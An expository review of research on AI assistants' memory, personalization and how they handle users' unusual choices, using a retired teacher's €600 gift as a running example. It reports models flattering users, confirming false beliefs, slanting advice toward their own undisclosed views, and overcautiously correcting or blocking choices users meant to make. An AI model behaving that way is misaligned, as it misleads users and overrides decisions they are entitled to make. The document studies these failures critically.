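Researchers call it sycophancy when an assistant agrees with or praises a user at the expense of accuracy. *PersistBench* (2026) tests three forms that memory can encourage: repeating the user's beliefs, praising the user's self-image, and deferring to expertise the user claims. Suppose the assistant has a note that the teacher taught for 35 years and thinks homework is useless. If she asks what research says about homework, a sycophantic assistant will repeat her own opinion.

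In *Recalling Too Well* (2026), models that used memory systems flattered users more than models that simply read the earlier conversations. The step that extracts notes from conversations contributed substantially to the increase. One possible reason is that notes leave out doubt, so "I sometimes wonder whether homework does any good" can become "User thinks homework is useless".

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes a useful control in which the model answers the same question with no profile, with the user's own profile, and with the profile of a very different person. If the other person's profile makes the model as agreeable as the user's own does, then any profile is enough to cause the flattery.

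A preference trial is poor at catching flattery, because people may like it. For questions with a factual answer, a developer should also check whether memory makes the answers less accurate.

### Personal memory in software work

Entezami and Endres (2026), in *Biased or Personalized?*, watched 20 people build personal websites with their own ChatGPT accounts. Thirteen noticed personalization, and opinions on it were divided. People liked it when it saved effort, such as when ChatGPT filled in their professional skills, but disliked it when details from unrelated conversations kept returning. Some wanted ChatGPT to remember the project but not personal facts. This observational study had no comparison version, so it shows what people thought of memory but not whether it improved their websites.

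All thirteen gave examples of personalized text, and nobody mentioned design or code. A separate experiment suggests that people may overlook personalization there. Entezami and Endres had two models generate 800 websites from requests that differed only in the user's name and age. In a sample of the personal websites, pink and purple appeared only on women's sites. DeepSeek listed knitting or crochet as a skill on all 15 sites for older women and woodworking on all 15 for older men, although neither was in the requests.

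The models made these sites in new chats with no memory, so they had only each person's name and age. They inferred the rest from a population prior for older women or older men. An older woman who programs and has never knitted might correct the list of skills, but she couldn't object to getting a simpler design without seeing the one a younger man would get.

### Trials in which personalization helped

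Personalization has helped in some trials. In Shenfeld and colleagues' test, described earlier, volunteers chose answers adapted to their tastes 67% of the time. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) reports a blinded study with 960 online participants, who answered a few preference questions about food or images. The gains seen with simulated users also appeared with people, although half of the participants were playing an invented persona.

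Other trials found little benefit from personalization. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 992 people to one of three chatbots for relationship advice. One chatbot remembered earlier sessions, one had a profile of the user based on a survey, and one had no personal information. Over five days, repeated use affected how competent, useful and close to them people found the chatbot more than personalization did. Each person used only one version, so participants could not compare them directly. Personalization did affect how people shared information and sought advice, so it can change behaviour without making a chatbot more appealing.

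In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), annotators picked out which facts about a user were relevant to a request, and models then used those facts. The annotators found the resulting answers only marginally better than generic ones, and some open models' answers got worse. Choosing the right facts therefore did not by itself make answers much better, at least as judged by people other than the user.

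In these trials, the successful methods learned from choices between possible answers, while the others mostly used facts about people's lives. Akbulut and colleagues also describe a 2026 study by Kirk and colleagues that compared two approaches directly. People preferred models fine-tuned on preference data both to models without personalization and to models given user information in the prompt. This fits the idea that knowing which answers someone likes is more useful than knowing about her hobbies, but the trials also differed in their tasks and measures.

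Many complaints about assistants may have little to do with memory. *UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,000 cases in which users of a Chinese assistant reacted badly to an answer. In 63.8% of them, the assistant's main fault was being too wordy, misunderstanding the request or leaving the task unfinished. Improving answers for everyone could fix many of these faults, although whether an answer is too wordy depends partly on the reader.

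### How many comparisons a trial needs

Suppose people truly prefer answers with memory 55% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no preference, a trial needs

n = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45))² / 0.05² ≈ 780

independent comparisons, not counting ties. If 18% of judgments are ties, as in the memory trial, the total rises to about 950. The memory trial had 673 judgments without ties, or about 224 for each set of instructions if they were evenly split. Even if all of those were independent, 224 judgments can reliably detect only a true preference of about 59% or more.

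Several judgments from one person aren't independent, because someone who likes personal touches in one answer will probably like them in the next. If each person gives m judgments, and ρ is the correlation between two judgments by the same person, the number needed becomes

780 × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

| Correlation | Judgments needed at 10 per person | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 780 | 78 |
| 0.05 | 1,130 | 113 |
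| 0.10 | 1,480 | 148 |
| 0.25 | 2,540 | 254 |

The last row is realistic. Shenfeld and colleagues' volunteers made 420 choices in the test phase, 15 each. If those choices had been independent, the margin of error would have been about 4.5 points, but the published margin is 9.6 points. A correlation of about 0.25 between choices made by the same volunteer would explain the difference.

When users judge answers inconsistently, a real preference looks smaller. If memory improves 60% of answers for a user and makes the other 40% worse, and she picks the better answer 80% of the time, she will choose the answer written with memory in only 56% of comparisons (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2).

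The same arithmetic applies to one person. The teacher's assistant could never collect the 780 comparisons needed to detect a slight preference, but about a dozen are enough if she picks one kind of answer 90% of the time. A developer can use the average result to set the default for everyone and a short test to find people who clearly want something else.

### When memory should affect an answer

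On this evidence, an assistant should use a memory only if leaving it out would make the answer worse for this person on this occasion. Some invented cases show how the rule works for the teacher.

| Her request | In memory | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| "Get me to Vienna by Friday" | "No flights" | Book the night train |
| "Get my nephew to Vienna by Friday" | "No flights" | Leave the note out, since he is the one travelling |
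| "Is flying safer than taking the train?" | She dislikes flying | Give the same facts as it would give anyone |
| "Find me a hotel in Vienna" | She had a hip operation in May | Choose one with a lift, without mentioning the operation |
| "Suggest a novel" | She likes trains, and the last two suggestions were about trains | Suggest something else |

Some requests are harder to place. Feng and colleagues propose asking how likely the user would be to phrase a request this way if she wanted her usual option:

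P(wish | request, memory) ∝ P(request | wish, memory) × P(wish | memory)

Suppose the assistant estimates from its memory that there is a 90% chance the teacher wants a train, but she asks for the fastest way to reach her sister in hospital. If she would say "fastest" 5% of the time when she wants a train and 50% of the time when she is willing to fly, the chance that she wants a train falls to 47%, so the assistant should ask her which she prefers. Feng and colleagues report that their method, which has a language model reason this way, fixed nearly 80% of the bad cases they had collected from a commercial assistant.

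Putting the rule in the prompt probably won't be enough. The conservative instructions in the memory trial were much the same, and people preferred the resulting answers by only 43.3% to 40.6%. In Lu and colleagues' tests, a stricter prompt raised the share of pairs that GPT-6 Astra got right from 17.9% to only 26.8%. A developer could instead have the assistant draft an answer without memory and then decide separately whether any note would improve it. Nobody has tested that procedure in a blind trial. Such a trial should use a random sample of users' questions and report each kind of request separately, because memory may help with bookings but make explanations worse.

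## Judging whether an unusual choice is a mistake

Sometimes the request itself looks wrong. Suppose the retired teacher tells her assistant to send €600 to a hospice, and most donors give about €60. She may have typed an extra zero, or she may mean €600. If she means it and the assistant sends €60, or blocks the payment to protect her savings, it has made a mistaken correction. A mistaken correction treats a choice that the principal meant and was entitled to make as an error.

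### How an accurate prior leads to mistaken corrections

Suppose 1% of donors truly want to give €600 and always enter that amount, and 2% of the rest enter it by a slip. Out of 10,000 donors, 100 enter €600 on purpose and 198 by mistake, so the chance that a stranger's €600 gift is a mistake is 198/298, or 66%. If w is the share of people who want the option and s is the slip rate among everyone else, Bayes' rule gives

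P(mistake | choice) = (1 − w)s / (w + (1 − w)s)

An assistant that corrects every such gift is right in about two-thirds of cases, but it overrules all 100 people who wanted to give €600. It does this because its beliefs about donors are accurate. If it wrongly believed that 10% of donors wanted to give €600, it would put the chance of a mistake at only 15% and would probably send the money.

| Situation | Want the option | Slip rate | Chance of a mistake |
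|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger, one choice | 1% | 2% | 66% |
| Stranger, rarer preference | 0.1% | 2% | 95% |
| Stranger, action that is harder to do by accident | 1% | 0.1% | 9% |
| Person whose history makes the preference plausible | 30% | 2% | 4.5% |
| Stranger who makes the choice twice, with independent slips | 1% | 2% each time | 3.8% |

The slip rate matters as much as the rarity of the preference, so a developer should measure it, for example by counting how often people cancel a payment soon after making it. The teacher's earlier gifts might raise the 1% to 30%, which would leave a 4.5% chance that this gift is a mistake. On her first day the assistant has no such history, but a second identical request would lower the chance of a mistake to 3.8%.

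A second request is less informative if the same thing could cause both slips. If a confusing form causes half of the people who slip once to slip again, the chance that the choice is a mistake is still about 50% after someone makes it twice.

A person's history can also lead the assistant to correct a choice that wasn't a mistake. Suppose the assistant is 97% sure that the teacher wants trains, and people who want trains ask for a flight by mistake 2% of the time. When she asks for a flight, the formula gives a 39% chance that she made a mistake, although she may be flying because her sister is in hospital. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) studies this problem by examining whether users can revise a direction they gave an assistant earlier.

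These calculations cover slips, in which people do something they didn't intend. People also make mistakes that they intend at the time, because they believe something false or give in to a temptation they later regret. Repetition doesn't rule these out. Suppose 2% of the people who don't really want to give €600 have a lasting bias that makes them give it every time. The chance of a mistake is then 66% whether someone has given once or two hundred times.

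### Why behaviour can't separate preferences from errors

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that this is a general problem. It describes a person by a reward function R, which gives the value she places on each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns those values into behaviour and contains all her biases and limitations. An observer sees only the behaviour, π = p(R).

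Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because one can always choose a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the reward function is. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any set of preferences. The teacher's gifts, for example, have at least four explanations.

| What she values | How she acts |
|---|---|
| Helping the hospice | She does what serves her values |
| Keeping her money | She does the opposite of what serves her values |
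| Nothing | She follows a fixed routine, whatever her values |
| Making each payment for its own sake | She does what serves her values |

All four fit every gift she has made and predict the same gifts in future, so more observation won't show which is right. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

Choosing the simplest explanation does not reliably rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner and the reward function, and some absurd explanations are among the simplest by this measure. The "fixed routine" explanation needs little more than a description of what she does. The "opposite" explanation is about as short as the sensible one, because it only reverses the sign of her values and of how she acts on them.

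A sensible explanation also has to describe her biases in detail, such as how much an irrelevant number changes what she would pay for chocolate, and why it affects her less when she buys wine. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore expect it to be longer than the absurd ones, though they argue for this without proving it. Their results on simplicity also assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible explanation is very short.

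Competing explanations can also be ordinary. In the paper's poker example, Alice has strong cards, Bob is betting confidently, and Alice calls. Her call is consistent with two opposite goals. She may want to win Bob's money and trust her cards, or she may want to flatter him by losing and take his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand.

Economists have the same difficulty. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that choices alone don't reveal a person's values, beliefs and patience. With ten situations and two possible actions in each, behaviour provides 10 numbers, but a full explanation has 211 unknowns. To get around this, economists usually assume that values and beliefs follow a simple mathematical form.

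*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) applies the point to personal archives. If two possible people would leave the same record but want different things, any method that uses only the record will be wrong at least half the time for one of them. The paper adds that reliable statements from the person, interventions or justified assumptions can tell the two apart.

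### The assumption that people want what most people want

People judge one another's mistakes every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share beliefs about what others are likely to value and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. These beliefs, which they call normative assumptions, can't be learned from observation alone.

One such assumption is that people want what most people want, and an assistant that relies on its population prior can easily adopt it. The €600 gift example already contains a mild version. Payment records would show only that 2.98% of donors gave €600, and they would look the same whether all of those donors meant to or none did. The split into 1% who wanted to give €600 and about 2% who gave it by mistake has to come from other evidence, such as cancelled payments, or from an assumption.

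Assuming that an unusually large gift is a mistake is useful for most people, because it catches errors such as an extra zero. But if a teacher really does want to give away large sums, the assistant can explain each gift as another instance of the same bias, so no number of gifts will count as evidence that she is generous. The assistant could be wrong about what she wants even if it predicted everything she does.

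Assuming instead that people want whatever they choose would protect the teacher but fail other people. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A better starting point is that a choice reflects what the person wants unless there is specific evidence of an error. This is still an assumption, but it lets the teacher's own choices and statements count in her favour.

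### Learning biases from data

One reply to Armstrong and Mindermann is to model the errors people are known to make. Evans and colleagues wrote a program that allows for false beliefs and temptation. To model temptation, it divides the value of a future outcome by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k is the person's impatience. If k is 1 and the delay is in days, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the person takes the $100. A month earlier, $100 in 30 days is worth 3.23 and $110 in 31 days is worth 3.44, so the same person plans to wait for the $110.

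In one test, a simulated diner chose a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. The program estimated a 59% chance that the diner preferred the café, because temptation could explain the doughnuts. When the model left out temptation, the program inferred that the diner preferred doughnuts. Even if the 59% estimate is right, an assistant that steered all such diners to the café would be wrong about 41% of them.

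Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the errors from data instead of specifying them in advance. They trained a neural network on simulated agents that moved around a grid and had biases such as overconfidence and short-sightedness. They used the network to infer what the agents wanted, and measured how much of the maximum possible reward one could get by pursuing those goals.

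| Assumption about the agents | Share of possible reward |
|---|---|
| They never make errors | 67% |
| Their errors are random | 80% |
| Biases learned, with the agents' goals known in most examples | 90% |
| Biases learned, starting from the assumption that agents are nearly rational | 86% |
| Biases learned, without that starting assumption | 3% |

Learning the biases helped, but only when the researchers supplied some of the goals or assumed that the agents were mostly sensible. The 3% in the last row is what we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. For the teacher's assistant, the equivalent of known goals would be times when the teacher said what she wanted and then corrected her own slip.

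A known bias can even reveal a preference. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a situation in which a rational person stays away from a hole whichever of two rewards she prefers, so an observer can't infer her preference from her path. An overoptimistic person takes the risk and heads for her favourite, so her path reveals it.

Other biases are much harder to detect. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers people who misperceive the results of their choices. If someone remembers half of her bad journeys as good, a train that is good 40% of the time will seem good 70% of the time. She will book it in the same pattern as someone with an accurate memory whose train really is good 70% of the time, so an observer who sees only the bookings can't tell them apart.

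Biechy and colleagues show that deliberately giving people a run of bad results can expose confirmation bias, because those who discount bad news keep making the same choice while others stop. The test doesn't detect every kind of fixed bias, and an assistant shouldn't disrupt the teacher's journeys to run it. It could instead show her the train's punctuality record and see whether she still wants to book.

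### Asking people and using their reasons

Asking the user can supply information that past behaviour lacks. Suppose everyone who meant to give €600 confirms it when asked, and 5% of those who chose the amount by mistake confirm it carelessly. Confirmation then lowers the chance that a stranger's gift is a mistake from 66% to 9%.

Answers can be unreliable too. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's assessments of their own values change even with the order of the questions. They also describe a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which some participants changed their view of what was rational after hearing an argument. If the assistant asks "Are you sure? Most people give a tenth of that", it may talk the teacher out of a gift she wanted to make.

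People also find it hard to describe their preferences in general terms. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, had 267 Americans choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. When participants faced 13 new pairs, Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 74% of their choices from their earlier choices and 71% from their instructions. Two earlier choices were enough to match the accuracy of predictions from the instructions. Earlier choices had the largest advantage over instructions for people whose decisions most often departed from the standard theory of rational choice under risk.

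This is good evidence about predicting choices but not about identifying mistakes, because Ellis and Huang treat the later choices as correct. If someone writes "take the higher average payment" and then picks the lower one, they count the instruction as a failure, even though the choice may be the mistake. An assistant that finds such a conflict still has to decide whether the instruction or the choice better reflects what the person wants.

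Knowing the reason for an unusual choice can help an assistant judge whether it was a mistake. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) adds a short explanation to each choice, such as "I prefer this path because it avoids collisions". The method splits the reward into a part that matches the stated reason and a part that doesn't, and trains the first part to explain the choice. This makes the model less likely to learn from a feature that was present by coincidence.

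If the teacher says that the €600 is for the hospice's new roof, a typing error becomes much less likely, and the assistant has a fact it can check. But people don't always know why they chose something, and she may not want to explain, so her silence isn't evidence of a mistake.

### When a machine should obey

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, study when a robot should carry out an order that it thinks is a mistake. In their model, a person gives a series of orders, and the robot uses them to estimate how much she values different features of the outcome. It can then follow the order or do something else. The benefit of letting it decide is

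Δ = E[value of the robot's action − value of the ordered action]

A robot that always obeys has a Δ of zero. If the person makes random errors and the robot's model of her is correct, a robot that acts on its best estimate does better on average, but only by sometimes disobeying. In the example of the €600 gift, if both kinds of error are equally bad, correcting strangers' gifts helps on average but harms everyone who meant to give that much.

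The robot's method of estimation matters most for the first order. A maximum-likelihood robot ignores the population prior and picks the preferences that make the order most probable. Someone who wants to give €600 has a 100% chance of placing this order, and someone who doesn't has a 2% chance, so the robot sends the money. A robot with a prior multiplies these chances by the share of people in each group, 1% and 99%. It gets 1% and 1.98%, and concludes that the order is a mistake.

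Milli and colleagues prove that the maximum-likelihood robot follows a first order whenever some possible preferences would make that order the best one, provided the estimated preferences can be strong enough. They describe this as giving people the "benefit of the doubt". A robot with a prior isn't guaranteed to do this. The result suggests that an assistant should rely on its population prior when the teacher hasn't said what she wants, and give it much less weight when she has. The prior is still useful for deciding when to ask, because an assistant that ignored it entirely would send every gift with an extra zero typed by mistake.

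The robot's model may also be wrong. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, a robot whose model lacked features that the person cared about disobeyed too often, and sometimes did worse than one that always obeyed. Irrelevant features in the model made the robot more obedient, and it still did better than one that always obeyed. If the assistant's model of travel includes price and time but not emissions, the teacher's choices of night trains will look like repeated errors.

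Milli and colleagues also propose a test for features missing from the robot's model. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks how often its own estimate would have led it to follow them. If it would often have disobeyed, it concludes that its model is incomplete and keeps obeying. So if an assistant would repeatedly overrule a new user, the developer should first suspect a flaw in the assistant's model of her.

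Armstrong and Mindermann see a danger in the argument for disobedience, since a robot that best served an irrational person's preferences would take control away from her. They acknowledge that their formal framework doesn't capture self-determination. Milli and colleagues recommend that machines err towards obedience while their models of people are imperfect.

### Unwise decisions in English law

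In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* covers decisions made on behalf of people who can't make their own. It requires others to assume that a person has capacity unless someone establishes that she doesn't, and to take all practicable steps to help her decide. They may not treat her as unable to decide "merely because" her decision is unwise. The government's explanatory notes to the Act say that a person with the necessary ability has the right to make "irrational or eccentric decisions".

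The *Court of Protection Guide Version 3.3* (2024), from the barristers' chambers Serjeants' Inn, summarises a related rule that a person's age, appearance or assumptions based on her behaviour cannot establish that she lacks capacity. The Isle of Man Government's *Capacity Act Code of Practice* lists similar principles in a newer law from 2023.

The legal test concerns how a person reaches a decision. Legal Action Group's *An overview of the Mental Capacity Act 2005* lists the abilities involved: understanding the relevant information, retaining it, weighing it and communicating a decision. The teacher's age and the size of her gift therefore don't show that she lacks capacity. If she couldn't understand that the money would leave her account, that would be relevant.

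The Act distinguishes the quality of a decision from the person's ability to make it, and an assistant should do the same. The Act doesn't determine whether a particular payment is a slip, because people with full capacity also make typing errors.

### Soft and hard paternalism

Paternalism means interfering with someone's choice for her own good. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill considers a man about to cross a bridge without knowing it is unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, Mill thinks a bystander may pull him back, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river.

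Joel Feinberg developed this idea into what philosophers now call soft paternalism. *Mill versus Paternalism* (Arneson, 1980) quotes his rule that the state may prevent people from harming themselves only when their conduct is "substantially nonvoluntary", or when a temporary intervention is necessary to find out whether it is voluntary. If the man on the bridge knows the danger and still wants to cross, soft paternalism gives no reason to stop him.

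Hard paternalism also allows interference with voluntary choices. *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* quotes the doctrine Feinberg opposed, that preventing harm to the person herself is always a good reason for a criminal prohibition. The legal scholar Thaddeus Pope defends hard paternalism only under strict conditions, including that the evidence is strong, the interference prevents significant harm, and no morally preferable, less restrictive alternative exists.

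Under soft paternalism, the assistant could briefly hold the €600 payment to ask whether the teacher meant to send it, and would send it once she confirmed. Under hard paternalism, it might refuse even after she confirmed. Pope's conditions for hard paternalism would be difficult to meet for a gift she can afford, especially because asking her is less restrictive than refusing.

Soft paternalism depends on a fair test of what is voluntary. The lecture notes *Liberty-Limiting Principles and Justifications for Law* list Feinberg's signs of a non-voluntary choice as misinformation, neurosis, clouded judgment, and a risk so unreasonable that others may presume the choice isn't voluntary. An adviser who finds night trains or large gifts unreasonable could misuse the last sign to question any unusual choice. According to the notes, the aim is to determine whether the choice is voluntary, not whether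 it is wise.

### What counts as evidence of a mistake

An observation is evidence of a mistake if it is more common among mistakes than among choices that people meant to make.

| Observation | The teacher's case | Evidence of a mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| False belief about the facts | She thinks the hospice is still open, but it closed in spring | Yes |
| Conflict with her own aims | The gift would use money she asked the assistant to keep for an operation | Yes |
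| Haste | She approves five payments in ten seconds | Yes, mainly of a slip |
| Pressure from someone else | A caller is telling her what to type | Yes |
| Rarity | Few pensioners give away so much | Not by itself |
| The adviser's dislike | The assistant would rather she saved the money | No |

Suppose people are in a hurry when they make half of their mistakes but only a tenth of their intended choices. Knowing that someone is in a hurry then multiplies the odds of a mistake by five. For a €600 gift from someone with the teacher's history, the chance of a mistake rises from 4.5% to 19%. That may be high enough for the assistant to ask about the gift, but not to correct it.

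Rarity is different because everyone who truly wants a rare option is making a rare choice. It affects the starting estimate in Bayes' rule, so it can be a reason to check for a slip when slips are common. But it is not evidence that an intended choice is wrong, so it is no reason to ask again once the teacher has confirmed the amount and has her facts right.

People can easily mistake an adviser's dislike of a choice for evidence against it. *Behavior Latticing* (2026) warns that AI systems often phrase their output authoritatively, which hides the subjective judgments behind it. "This gift is too large" sounds like a fact about the gift, but the assistant may only be comparing it with what other people give. The teacher could check a more specific statement, such as "This gift would leave €200 in the account you use for rent."

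NICE, which publishes guidance for health and care services in England, warns that even a person chosen to support someone's decision may be exercising undue influence, duress or coercion. The teacher's history of generous giving offers her little protection, because someone who knows about it may target her for that reason. An assistant should therefore consider who is asking for the money as well as how much she usually gives.

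A conflict between aims is also weaker evidence of a mistake than a false belief is. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) suggests that an adviser may be useful for correcting inconsistencies over time, such as when people abandon a plan because a temptation is near. But the teacher's earlier plan doesn't automatically outrank her present wish. She may have forgotten the operation, or decided to postpone it so that the hospice can have its roof before winter. The assistant can point out the conflict, but only she can say which aim matters more to her.

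## Responding to unusual choices and checking that assistants do it well

When an assistant disagrees with a user's choice, it can carry the choice out, argue against it, change it without telling the user, or refuse. Developers have published rules about this, and researchers have begun to measure what models do in practice.

### How a model's own view affects its advice

In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) put 220 contested questions to six models, covering public policy, moral dilemmas, etiquette, software choices and how far to trust AI. The researchers first made each model pick a side several times on each question and treated its usual pick as the model's own view. They then started new conversations in which a user asked for help thinking the question through, leaning towards the model's side in half of them and against it in the other half. Two other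 models scored each reply from −4 to +4, with positive scores for replies that favoured the tested model's side.

If s₁ is the score when the user leans towards the model's side, and s₂ the score when the user leans against it, then

influence of the model's view = (s₁ + s₂) / 2

influence of the user's view = (s₁ − s₂) / 2

Grok 4.6, for example, rejected cancelling student debt whichever way the user leaned. Both replies scored +4, so the model's view had an influence of 4 and the user's view had an influence of 0. A model that always argued for the user's side would score +4 and −4, giving its own view an influence of 0 and the user's view an influence of 4. If a model took no side, both influences would be 0.

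When the researchers asked for one-sided arguments, all six models could argue for either side almost equally well, so the differences in their advice don't come from a lack of ability. For hypothetical cases about public policy, the next table shows the two influences and the share of replies without a verdict. The last column covers hypothetical cases on all subjects and shows how often the model stated a view as its own when it criticized the user's position.

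| Model | Model's influence | User's influence | No verdict | Critical replies that disclosed a view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 1.52 | 1.41 | 3% | 1% |
| Ministral 14B | 0.30 | 3.04 | 25% | 6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.25 | 2.84 | 13% | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.19 | 2.75 | 5% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 89% | 42% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.04 | 0.64 | 88% | 0% |

Claude and Muse look similar on policy questions, but when the researchers forced them to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the questions and Claude on 4%. Every model pushed its own view more than four times as hard on moral questions as on policy questions.

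Across all subjects, when the models had picked the opposite side from the user, they one-sidedly criticized the user's position 46% of the time, compared with 16% when they had picked the same side. In 85% of the critical replies, the model didn't disclose a view of its own. When the user faced the decision personally, the replies followed the user's view less than in the hypothetical cases, and the share of all replies that disclosed a view rose from 8% to 15%.

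The researchers also tested whether the model's view caused the slant, using the three models whose internal numbers they could change. They found the direction in those numbers that separated agreement with the user from disagreement, then shifted the numbers along it, away from each model's own view. Qwen's average score went from +1.29 to −1.76, and Ministral's advice also reversed, but Muse's barely changed. A random shift of the same size didn't have this effect.

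A slanted reply is sometimes fine. When a user leaned towards standing up in a plane that was still taxiing, Claude pointed out that the seatbelt sign was on for a reason, a reminder anyone in that position could use. But Claude also told a user who thought it wrong to ask friends about their rent that this view was "probably too absolute", which is closer to replacing one person's manners with another's. The gap between 46% and 16% includes both kinds of criticism. The study also relied on AI judges and a single English wording for each type of request. Many people hold each of the opposing views, so the results don't show how models treat a choice that hardly anyone makes.

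### Support and resistance in real conversations

In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues used language models to classify 308,210 Claude conversations from one week in February 2025 that called for judgment as well as facts. Users expressed values in 64.3% of them. The published figures imply that when users expressed values, Claude supported those values 66% of the time, acknowledged them neutrally 15%, reframed them 10% and resisted them 8%.

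Claude strongly resisted users mostly when they asked for harmful or unethical material. Reframing, in which Claude acknowledged a concern but suggested another way to see it, was most common in conversations about mental health and relationships. Reframing matters more when the user is atypical. If the retired teacher says she wants to be more honest with her sister and the assistant talks about validating feelings, it may be helping her or replacing her aim with a more common one. The classification doesn't distinguish between these cases. Most of the conversations also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic has long since replaced.

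Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million Claude conversations from December 2025 for three risks to users' own judgment: that users might come to believe something false, hand moral judgments to the assistant, or let it make decisions that depend on personal values. Each risk was severe in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. At least one was moderate or severe in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health, and under 1% of those about software.

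Some users asked Claude for complete romantic messages, with instructions on when to send them, and apparently sent them word for word. A few later regretted it and wrote things like "it wasn't me". Signs that someone had actually acted against their own values appeared in 0.018% of conversations, which is probably an underestimate because people who regret a message may never return to say so. For the teacher's assistant, the riskiest task may be writing a letter to her nephew, even though booking a train costs more.

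### The case for an assistant that objects

An assistant can also fail people by agreeing with everything. When Claude risked distorting someone's beliefs in Sharma and colleagues' data, it most often did so by confirming them. In some severe cases, it treated coincidences and technical glitches as proof that the user was being stalked. Memory can encourage such flattery, but a model can also flatter a user it knows nothing about.

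User ratings are a poor safeguard. Users rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk approvingly more often than average. Integrity Institute's *When Constitutional AI Outpaces the Technology* describes a 2026 study in *Science* in which people found flattering answers more trustworthy. They also became more convinced that they were right in a dispute and less willing to apologize.

An assistant that objects can tell the user something she doesn't know. If the hospice closed in spring, for example, the teacher needs to know before the money leaves her account. Being willing to object also makes the assistant's agreement more useful, because she would learn little from the agreement of an assistant that would have approved anything.

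Sharma and colleagues offer a way to separate helpful objections from harmful ones. They consider people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. By this standard, an assistant helps the teacher when it tells her that the hospice has closed, but if it tells her that a pensioner ought to keep her money, it pressures her on a value judgment that is hers to make.

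### What developers' rules say about autonomy

*Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) does the same for OpenAI's models. The comparison below uses the October 2025 version of the *Model Spec*. OpenAI updated it in August 2026, but none of the changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) concerns adults' autonomy.

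| Situation | Anthropic's rule | OpenAI's rule |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant disagrees with a choice | Voice the concern, then respect the user's wishes | Push back politely, then respect the user's decision |
| The user hasn't stated a preference | Find the most plausible reading, without assuming too much about what she "really" wants | Assume the preferences of "an average, reasonable human being" |
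| The request may contain a mistake | Ask if it is genuinely ambiguous | Ask before any potentially costly action |
| An action is hard to undo | Give more weight to the possible harm | Prefer a reversible alternative and limit side effects |

The two companies agree on the main point, that the assistant may object but the user decides. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company wants models to follow instructions even when some people would dislike the result, because it values human autonomy and intellectual freedom.

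OpenAI's second rule makes the population prior the official default, but it must never override a user's instructions, so "no flights" still takes priority. However, the prior can also affect how an assistant applies the rule on pushing back, which covers requests that seem to go against the user's best interests. An assistant that infers those interests from what an average person wants could object to every large gift the teacher makes.

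Anthropic's document is more specific about excessive caution. It lists faults such as lecturing people who haven't asked for ethical guidance, doing a watered-down version of a task without saying why, and asking more questions than a simple task needs. It also suggests imagining 1,000 different users sending the same message and choosing the best response to all of them. When strangers enter €600 for a gift, asking a short question is better for the whole group than sending every gift or correcting every amount. After some confirm the amount, the group to imagine is only those who confirmed, most of whom mean it.

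Models don't always follow the rules their companies publish. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to be wary of promoting its own views and never to mislead through selective emphasis. But in the advice study, Claude Sonnet 5 disclosed no view of its own in 58% of the replies that criticized the user's position, and that was the best result of the six models. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a set of tests that OpenAI built to measure how well its models follow the *Model Spec*.

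### A procedure for unusual choices

The rules and the evidence suggest five steps. They are a proposal for developers to test, shown here with the teacher's €600 gift.

1. Check the facts that don't require her time. The assistant can look up whether the hospice is still open, whether the account number belongs to it, and whether she has enough money.
2. State a material concern once. A concern is material if it gives her a fact that she may not know and that could change her decision. "This would leave €200 in the account you use for rent" qualifies. "Most people give much less" doesn't.
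3. Ask a question only if the answer would change what the assistant does. If it would send the money whatever she replied, the question only delays her. It has a reason to ask whether she meant €600 or €60, because it would send a different amount.
4. Carry out the choice as she made it. The assistant sends the full €600, on the day she named, without adding a softer message. If it won't do part of the task, it tells her which part.
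5. Record the choice as a preference, with its reason and limits. A useful note would be "Confirmed €600 to the hospice in March, for the roof." "Tends to overspend on charity" would turn the assistant's disapproval into a fact about her.

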